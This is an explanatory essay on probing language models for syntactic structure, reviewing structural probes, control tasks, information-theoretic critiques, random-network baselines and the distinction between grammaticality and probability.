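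Two of the three links are right, which gives an undirected unlabelled attachment score of 67%. The score is called undirected and unlabelled because it doesn't depend on which word in a pair is the head or what kind of relation they have. The head is always the shallower of two linked words, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree.

On newspaper text, the best layer of the larger BERT model scored 82.5% and ELMo scored 77.0%. Linking each word to the next one would score 48.9%, because so many English words link to a neighbour. An ELMo-like network with an untrained layer scored 59.8%, so the trained model's advantage was much smaller than its raw score might suggest. B could reduce BERT's 1,024 numbers per word to between 64 and 128 without losing accuracy.

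### Which layers, and which models

At about the same time, other researchers probed for a wider range of properties. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced edge probing, in which the probe receives activations for parts of a sentence and labels them or the relation between them. They applied it to four models, including BERT and ELMo. A second paper by Tenney and others that year compared BERT's layers. According to Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), it found simpler properties in the lower layers and more complex ones higher up, with dependency syntax around layers 5 and 6. The order resembled the stages of older language software, which identified parts of speech, then sentence structure, then meaning.

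The general pattern has replicated better than the exact layers. Kulmizev and colleagues' structural probes worked best on layers 7 and 8 of a multilingual BERT. When Agarwal and colleagues trained probes on a more varied set of 32 models, attachment scores usually peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the peak was in the first half of the layers.

The broadest set of probing results comes from *Holmes*, a benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues that covers 66 linguistic phenomena in English with 208 datasets. They reviewed 274 earlier studies and found that only three models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks, which made it hard to compare models. For Holmes, they trained linear probes on the last layer of 59 models. They split each dataset 70/10/20 into training, development and test sets unless it came with its own split, and ran each probe five times with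 different random seeds.

Probes did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning and discourse (how sentences fit together). This fits the behavioural results, but the comparison is rough. Some datasets have more possible labels, fewer examples or less obvious answers, so a lower score for discourse may reflect a harder test.

Comparisons between models on the same datasets are more informative. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that read text in both directions, like BERT, beat other models on a dataset 52% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those that read only from left to right. Waldis and colleagues think this is because a left-to-right model has less context for words early in a sentence. For example, when it processes the first "the", it has no access to the noun that follows. Larger models generally did better, but even a 70-billion-parameter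 version of Llama 2 represented the parts of speech of very common words less consistently than BERT.

Some of the gap between BERT and Llama 2 probably comes from the choice to probe the last layer, so the gap doesn't show that BERT encodes more grammar. Syntax is usually easiest to recover from the middle layers. In a left-to-right model, the last layer has to predict the next word and may keep less information about the current one. The models are also old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023.

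### Where structural probes go wrong

A single attachment score averages over easy and difficult links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using 80,000 artificial sentences whose structure they controlled. They trained structural probes on ordinary annotated English, using activations from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, and then checked whether the probes linked each verb to its subject. They did the same with polar probes, a newer variant that also predicts the direction and type of each link.

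The main problem was a bias towards nearby words. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where no other noun could be mistaken for the subject, accuracy fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the subject and verb were three words apart. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover, but the distance between the words mattered more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the probes did better on "fox" and "protects", which are deepest in the tree but side by side, than on the outer pairs.

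The bias also affects the simplest attractor sentences. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", probes tended to link the verb to both the subject and the attractor, much like the invented probe in the example above. The polar probe made more mistakes when the attractor had the *same* number as the subject. Agreement tests would suggest the opposite, since in those tests an attractor causes trouble because its number is different. But the probe receives activations from a sentence that already contains the verb, so the verb's form can help it rule out a noun that doesn't match, which isn't possible when both nouns match.

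But the probes weren't just picking up on familiar combinations of words, because the predictability of the words made little difference to their performance. Overall, they did far better than methods that linked nearby words or used the raw distances between activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the errors. Most links in the training sentences were between neighbouring words, which could have taught the probes to favour short links. The models might also encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or they might not encode it accurately. Training new probes on sentences with more long links would help to separate these explanations.

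*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measured the probe's accuracy separately for 42 kinds of link between words. In BERT, the probe was good at recovering links within set phrases and bad at recovering links between clauses, such as the one in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Three measures accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between kinds of link: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the head words were. The results were similar in four other models, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

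The effect of diversity is interesting because a rule of grammar should apply equally to any suitable word. Vigneaux and colleagues take it as a sign that the models' representation of syntax is only partly abstract. The effect could also mean that a single linear map fits a wide variety of words poorly, which would be a limitation of the probe.

### The grammar comes from the labels

A structural probe is trained on existing sentence trees, and linguists disagree about how to draw them. In "Keys to cabinets vanish", Universal Dependencies links "keys" directly to "cabinets", because it gives priority to relations between content words. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), links "keys" to "to", and "to" to "cabinets". A probe that recovered the first tree perfectly would score only 67% against the second on this sentence.

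Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes to recover Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) from the activations of multilingual BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. On average, the probes recovered UD more accurately, by three percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and by four when all the layers were combined. The gap was more than ten points in Italian and Japanese at some layers, while in Basque and Turkish the probes tended to recover SUD more accurately.

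The probe's advantage on Universal Dependencies over SUD seems to have a lot to do with the shape of the trees, so it isn't clear evidence that BERT's activations match one theory of grammar better. SUD trees tend to be taller, with longer chains of links from the root, because function words like "to" sit between content words. The advantage was larger in languages where SUD added more height (a correlation of 0.82). When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on the two schemes, adjusting BERT's own weights as well, the parsers did almost equally well (89.9% and 89.6%). So SUD is harder to recover from these activations with this kind of probe, but it isn't harder to learn in general.

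A probe can also respond to differences that are not in its labels. Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, used questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The distance between "what" and the last verb is the same in all three dependency trees. In Minimalism, a theory developed from Noam Chomsky's work, the distance varies because the clauses after "see", "expect" and "think" have different amounts of hidden structure. Kennedy applied Hewitt and Manning's published BERT probe to 18,252 such questions and found that the probe's distances varied between the types. She attributes this variation to Minimalist structure in BERT's activations.

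Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found a related pattern in 13 newer models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They measured the distance between the second subject and its verb, which are always one link apart in the dependency tree. The probe's distance was shortest for "he ate", longer for "him eat" and longest for "him to eat". They argue that Minimalism predicts this ranking and that neither word order nor clause complexity can explain it.

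Two surface features could together also explain the result. "He ate" looks like a typical subject and verb, so a probe trained on ordinary English should place the two words close together. "Him to eat" has an extra word in the middle, and structural probes are biased by how far apart words are in the sentence. To rule out this explanation, Chen and Chin replaced the activation of the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") with one from another type of question, leaving the words of the sentence unchanged. In eight of the 13 models, the distance from "what" to the second subject and the distance from that subject to its verb moved in opposite directions, as their account predicts. This is hard to explain by surface features alone, but the other five models didn't show this pattern.

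### What a result literally says

In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt (2019) notes that a probe's success shows only that the probe can extract a property from the activations.

In Hewitt and Manning's main positive result, a linear map applied to activations from layer 15 of the larger BERT model recovered 82.5% of the syntax tree links in new sentences, compared with 59.8% for the best baseline. They trained the map on newspaper sentences from the same source, with trees in one particular scheme. Changing the scheme, the layer or the type of sentence could change the score, so "BERT encodes syntax trees" is a reasonable summary only if the reader knows about those conditions.

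A negative result means that one kind of probe, trained one way on one set of activations, did not beat its baseline. Training can matter even when the probe's form stays the same. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same kind of parameters but a different training objective, and the parser had a higher attachment score in seven of nine languages. The choice of layer can matter even more. In the three-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model, Agarwal and colleagues got low attachment scores from most layers, but more than 70% from layer 13. If they had probed only a few layers and missed that one, they could easily have concluded that T5 encodes very little syntax.

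## Whether the information is in the model or in the probe

A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which labels. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), the activation for "walk" makes the word easy to identify, so a probe can learn from its training labels that "walk" is a verb. In that case, the model has encoded only the word's identity, and the grammatical information comes from the probe's training.

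Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a model's activations preserve everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### Random labels as a control

To measure that skill, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, which have the same form as a linguistic task but arbitrary answers. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "adverb". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might be an adverb in every sentence, and "the" a plural noun. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with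 which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes and multilayer probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo. A multilayer probe is a small neural network. It computes many weighted sums, called hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero, and then combines the results, so it can learn patterns that a linear probe can't. These are the percentages correct:

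| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger multilayer probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but was far better at learning random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorize so many arbitrary tags could also have memorized many of the real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it didn't reliably help.

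The results were worse for sentence structure. In the real task, the probe had to find each word's head in the dependency tree. In the control task, a random draw decided whether each word in the vocabulary would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which is roughly a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. But it also found more of the real heads than the bilinear probe did, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees.

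Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit more from memorization because words are easier to identify there.

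Researchers still use control tasks. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probe accuracy, and researchers now design them around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

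There are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a measure of what a model encodes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always gets the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

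*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. It replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the model, and this method scored 74.48% on random tags. By the usual reasoning, that made it the least selective method in the comparison, though another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

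The ELMo results are another reason to doubt that assumption. The same kind of linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from the first layer but about 65% from the second, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity is a good warning that a high score may be due to memorization, but it doesn't measure how much of the score is due to memorization.

### Why a perfect probe would be uninformative

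Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They argued that if probing is supposed to measure how much information activations contain about grammar, the answer is known in advance and does not depend on the model.

Their argument uses mutual information. Let T be a word's tag and R the model's activations. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

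I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe provides an estimate. The probe gives each possible tag a probability, and its average loss on the correct tags, H_probe(T | R), can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_probe(T | R)

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the entropy of the tag, H(T), was 3.61 bits, and their best probe on a multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A better probe could only bring this bound closer to the true value, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the answer.

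The next part of the argument compares the activations with the sentence itself, S:

1. The model computes R from S by a fixed procedure. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information about T but never add any. So I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Different sentences almost certainly produce different activations, because an exact match between two long lists of real numbers is extremely unlikely. In principle, then, some function can recover S from R.
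3. Recovering S is also a form of processing, so the inequality applies to it too. This gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
4. Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so I(T; R) = I(T; S).

BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produce different activations. An unlimited probe could recover the original words from the activations and analyse them itself. Its score would then measure a property of English, namely how far a sentence determines the tags of its words.

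Real probes fall far short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The word can be recovered from BERT's activations, so in theory they must contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors. But the part-of-speech probes did better with BERT in only five of 11 languages. In Basque, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. This is consistent with the theorem, because a probe trained on a limited number of sentences can't extract all the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call on researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

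Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that probing is meaningless. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. A language model may similarly turn a string of words into a form from which grammar is easy to read. This seems to me to describe correctly what most probing studies are looking for, but we still have to say what "easy" means.

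### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define ease by how much work it takes to learn the labels. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The message can be short if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

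In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Neither side has a trained probe at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until they run out of labels. With m blocks, the total length is:

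L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), for i = 1 to m − 1

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 32 labels, each "singular" or "plural", and two probes that end up equally good. One learns real labels and the other learns random ones. The table gives invented probabilities for the correct label, with the cost of each block:

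| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nothing | 0.50 (4.00 bits) | 0.50 (4.00 bits) |
| 5–8 | First 4 | 0.80 (1.29 bits) | 0.50 (4.00 bits) |
| 9–16 | First 8 | 0.95 (0.59 bits) | 0.70 (4.12 bits) |
| 17–32 | First 16 | 0.95 (1.18 bits) | 0.95 (1.18 bits) |
| Total | | 7.06 bits | 13.30 bits |

By the last block, the two probes performed equally well. But the random labels took almost twice as many bits in total to encode, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

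Voita and Titov found the same pattern in real data. A multilayer probe trained on ELMo's context-independent word vectors was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). But the code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

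They also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe and removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, which suggests that needing few examples and needing only a simple probe reflect the same regularity in the activations.

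### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues take a different approach, which builds on earlier work by Xu and others. They choose a family of probes, V, and count only the information that some member of V can use:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains when the best probe in V predicts it from R. If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the proof above applies. If V contains only linear probes, the proof fails, because a linear probe usually can't undo the model's calculations. Processing a sentence can then increase the usable information in it.

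Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the score for the activations, which can hide what the activations add. Suppose a probe tags 90% of words correctly from fixed word vectors and only 60% from a layer's activations, but 97% when it has both. Subtraction gives −30 points, as if the layer were useless. Conditional probing instead compares the probe that has both inputs with the probe that has only the word vectors, which gives +7 points.

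Conditional probing helped to settle the question about ELMo's layers. With simple subtraction, the first LSTM layer had 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from lost information about the words themselves. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked also persisted into deeper layers than the usual method had indicated.

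### Why researchers still disagree about probes

These methods define ease of extraction differently. Voita and Titov count information as easy to extract if a probe can learn to find it from few examples or with a simple rule. Hewitt and colleagues ignore the number of examples and measure only how well the best probe in the family can do. Under their definition, a pattern that takes a million sentences to learn is as usable as one that takes a hundred, provided a linear probe can express both.

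Neither method removes the need to choose a probe. Voita and Titov's results were stable across the designs they tried, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that a researcher must still pick a family of probes before measuring code length. They treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. A researcher who chooses linear probes, for example, is hypothesizing that the model stores the property linearly.

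The main argument for simple probes is that they may show whether information is arranged so that other systems can easily use it. But a model could store a property in a more complicated form, which a simple probe would miss. The same errors can support either side. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, an error the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the multilayer probe was combining separate signs of "plural" and "name" in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so they are less likely to mislead researchers about what the activations contain.

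The two sides of this debate want to know different things, so no theorem can settle it. A powerful probe is better for finding out whether information has survived to a given layer, while a simple probe is better for finding out whether the model has put that information in a convenient form.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A more direct test is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, which can't have learned any grammar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting AI models, including probes, produce false findings on such networks. The title refers to a similar false finding from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting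 for chance results.

Its remedy is a significance test. Researchers train a probe on the real model, then train the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with random weights, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the real model outperforms all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them match it, p rises to 3/21, or about 0.14.

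The paper applied this test to BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for part of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews (positive or negative) beat guessing at every layer but didn't significantly beat the random networks at any layer.

BERT's other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns. The comparison measures how much training adds to this information.

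Training seems to add more for sentence structure than for parts of speech. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.3% from an untrained one. A bilinear probe for finding each word's syntactic head scored 89.7% with the trained layer and 79.9% with the untrained one. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to reconstruct trees that group words into phrases. The trees scored 82.6 out of 100 with RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 with a version of BERT that kept its word vectors but had random weights elsewhere.

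*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating random weights is an easy test. A trained model could pass it by learning which words tend to occur together, without learning how sentences are built.

### Models trained on scrambled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, provide a stricter comparison by training versions of RoBERTa on text without normal word order. For some versions, they shuffled all the words in each sentence, and for others they shuffled runs of up to four words, keeping each run intact. They trained another version on words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency, so its text had no sentences and no meaningful word combinations except names, which were kept whole.

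They then trained probes to find each word's head in normal sentences, and tested the models on agreement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first two columns are probing results on two collections of parsed text, and the last two are behavioural results on sentences from Linzen and colleagues and from Marvin and Linzen.

| Training text | Multilayer probe, web text | Linear probe, newspaper text | Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | Minimal pairs from templates |
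|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4 | 66.5 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 78.0 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| All words shuffled | 69.3 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 74.2 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

The normal model and the one trained on shuffled four-word runs scored almost the same on the probes but differed by 24 points on the agreement tests. Anyone who looked only at the probing results would have thought the two models encoded about the same amount of syntactic information.

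That comparison is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because a run of four words preserves a lot of grammar. Most links in English trees are short, so a model could learn many of them from the runs. The model trained on random words provides stronger evidence, because it had almost no opportunity to learn how words combine. The multilayer probe still found 74.2% of heads from that model's activations, only about six points fewer than from the normal model's. Much of the probe's success must therefore have come from the identity and position of the words, and from what the probe learned from more than 12,000 parsed sentences.

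The behavioural tests didn't always separate the models either. On nonsense sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, the normal model scored 68.7% and the one trained on four-word runs scored 69.5%. Sinha and colleagues still concluded that tests of a model's own predictions can reveal failures of syntax that trained probes miss.

### Sentences without meaning

A probe may also use meaning to guess structure, just as a model can choose "bark" because dogs bark. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with made-up words, like the "slithy toves" in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal English sentences, then tested them on sentences with many of the real words replaced by invented ones with suitable endings. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax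 should have done just as well.

Every probe did worse. One was trained to predict whole trees, and its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points, so meaning can't account for all its success. The structural probe did less well. With BERT, its lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length shrank by 53%. With GPT-2, it did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

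Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude from the drop that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. The probes were trained on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful clue. They also warn that even near-perfect scores would not show a deep understanding of syntax, because these probes predict very simple trees, whose links have no direction or type. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with just over a billion when the links have both.

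Another problem with made-up words is that they don't appear in the models' training data. Arps and colleagues avoided this by replacing words with real ones that occur in the same grammatical context. One of their sentences begins "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills". When they replaced a third or two thirds of the words, probes on four models still performed well. This suggests that unfamiliar words caused part of the drop in the Jabberwocky experiment, though the two studies used different probes and different kinds of tree. Together, the studies suggest that the activations contain information about structure that doesn't depend on meaning. They also suggest that a probe trained on ordinary text will use meaning as well if it helps.

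### Categories that linguists don't recognise

All the tests so far rely on the linguist's categories being real. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked whether a probe would also confirm a category that doesn't exist. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five constructions, such as passives and sentences with two objects ("I give his case some thought"). For each sentence, they averaged the activations from the last two layers of Pythia 1.4B, an open language model. A linear classifier distinguished the five constructions with average scores between 0.88 and 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

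They then used a clustering algorithm to split the examples of each construction into two groups by their activations, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99, higher than the scores for the real constructions. (The passives formed a single group, so there was nothing to classify.) Dunn and Eida could find no grammatical difference between the groups. One group, for example, included "he bought a gatehouse in the former Blackfriars priory", and the other included "He bought a postcard of brilliant blue sea and dazzling white ruins". If a linguist had proposed that the two groups were separate constructions, the probe's results would have strongly supported the proposal.

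Dunn and Eida say that the model has "hallucinated" constructions, but their experiment doesn't show that. They used a clustering algorithm to find groups that were far apart in the activations, then tested whether a classifier could separate those groups using the same activations, which it was almost bound to do. The groups might reflect topic, style or some unnamed mixture of features, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model treats them as units of grammar.

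The result is still a useful warning about probing. High accuracy shows that a line can separate two sets of activations, but a probe would also reach high accuracy on many other divisions of the same sentences. Showing that a division is grammatical requires other evidence. Some earlier studies also tested whether models understood what a construction means, and Dunn and Eida note that their false constructions would have passed only the identification part of such a study.

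## Telling ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones

A sentence can be improbable because it breaks a rule of grammar or because people rarely have a reason to say it. The probability a language model assigns to a sentence reflects both factors, so some linguists doubt that models can distinguish ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones. Other researchers have looked for the distinction, first in models' probabilities and more recently in their activations.

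In 1957, Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, though people were unlikely to say either. The example doesn't quite work, because the reversed string is about 38 times less probable when probability is estimated from three-word sequences, as Sprouse and colleagues note. In a better example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired".

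Agreement errors raise the same problem. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss two sentences from an article by Levy, Kim and Fox. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but it is short and contains a common slip. The other sentence also begins with "The key to the cabinets" and is grammatical, but it is long and describes something unusual, a key too rusty to go into its keyhole. Wang and colleagues argue that people are more likely to produce the ungrammatical sentence. But they report that GPT-2 gives the grammatical one 146 trillion times as much probability, which would undermine their point.

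The reported ratio is probably reversed. Both sentences start with the same five words, so the ratio depends only on what follows. For the reported ratio to hold, GPT-2 would have to give "are on the table" a probability below one in 146 trillion, even if it gave each of the 13 remaining words in the second sentence a probability of 1. That is far too low for four ordinary words. A ratio of that size in favour of the ungrammatical sentence is much more plausible, and the argument works only if the ratio runs in that direction.

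### The case against probability

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models (quoted in Wang et al.). Li and Kim (2026) report in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* that Katzir supported this with cases in which a model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

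Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, object to minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence without seeing a corrected version of it. They argue that if probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They looked for one in the probabilities that 13 open models assigned to sentences from BLiMP and a smaller test set. The best possible cut-off classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

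One could defend matched pairs as necessary to control for word frequency and meaning. Leivada and colleagues think that a model that needs such a comparison to tell good sentences from bad ones already differs from people. They also offer a simpler explanation for success on pairs: well-formed sentences may just be more common in the training text.

### Why pairs can work when a cut-off fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend minimal pairs with a simple model of how people produce text. A speaker has a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1), but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

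P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Suppose that errors are rare and that a reader can usually tell what an ungrammatical sentence was meant to say. For a minimal pair, with s grammatical and s′ ungrammatical, the formula then reduces to:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the small probability of an error, and A is a roughly constant term that accounts for the number of possible errors. Both lines contain log P(m), so subtracting one from the other cancels that term and leaves only the difference in log probability due to the error.

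Without a matched pair, the message can easily matter more than the error. Here are four sentences with invented probabilities, in which an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable:

| Message | Grammatical version | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The grammatical version is more probable in both pairs. But the common message with an error is 100 times as probable as the rare message without one, so no probability cut-off can classify all four sentences correctly. Hu and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2. People mostly talk about one moon, and the model gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

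Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical sentences yet give such overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The invented figures suggest that this is possible because the overlap involves sentences the model would hardly ever write. A model that picked one of the four sentences according to their probabilities would choose a grammatical one 99.9% of the time, because the grammatical version of the common message has nearly all the probability.

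Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and larger differences between them went with larger differences in people's ratings. The theory also predicts that this second link weakens when a pair's meanings are less closely matched, which happened in English but not clearly in Chinese.

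They then pooled the English sentences and tried five ways of scoring each one, including its average log probability per token and corrections for word frequency. They evaluated each method by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen grammatical sentence higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (The four invented sentences have an AUC of 0.75.) No method had an AUC above 0.75, although the same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

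This answers the cut-off argument well, because even a model that encodes grammar perfectly should give grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapping probabilities if it also encodes what people tend to talk about. It is weaker as evidence that models do encode grammar. The formula describes how people produce text, and a model that predicts the text well enough will show the same pattern whether or not it encodes grammar separately. Leivada and colleagues' simpler explanation is part of the theory, because ε is small only if people make few errors. To find out whether a model encodes grammaticality separately from likelihood, researchers have to examine its activations.

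### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and made a damaged copy of each one that was long enough. They inserted up to five random words, deleted up to five, or shuffled five neighbouring tokens. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?" They then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a sample of 5,000 damaged sentences, and it rejected about 94%.

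They then trained logistic probes on six models of one to nine billion parameters to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies, using the activation at the last token, usually a full stop. They chose the layer using damaged sentences held back from training, so the probes had no chance to learn the particular errors in BLiMP or the other human-judged tests. They compared the probes with each model's average log probability per token, which had worked better than the total.

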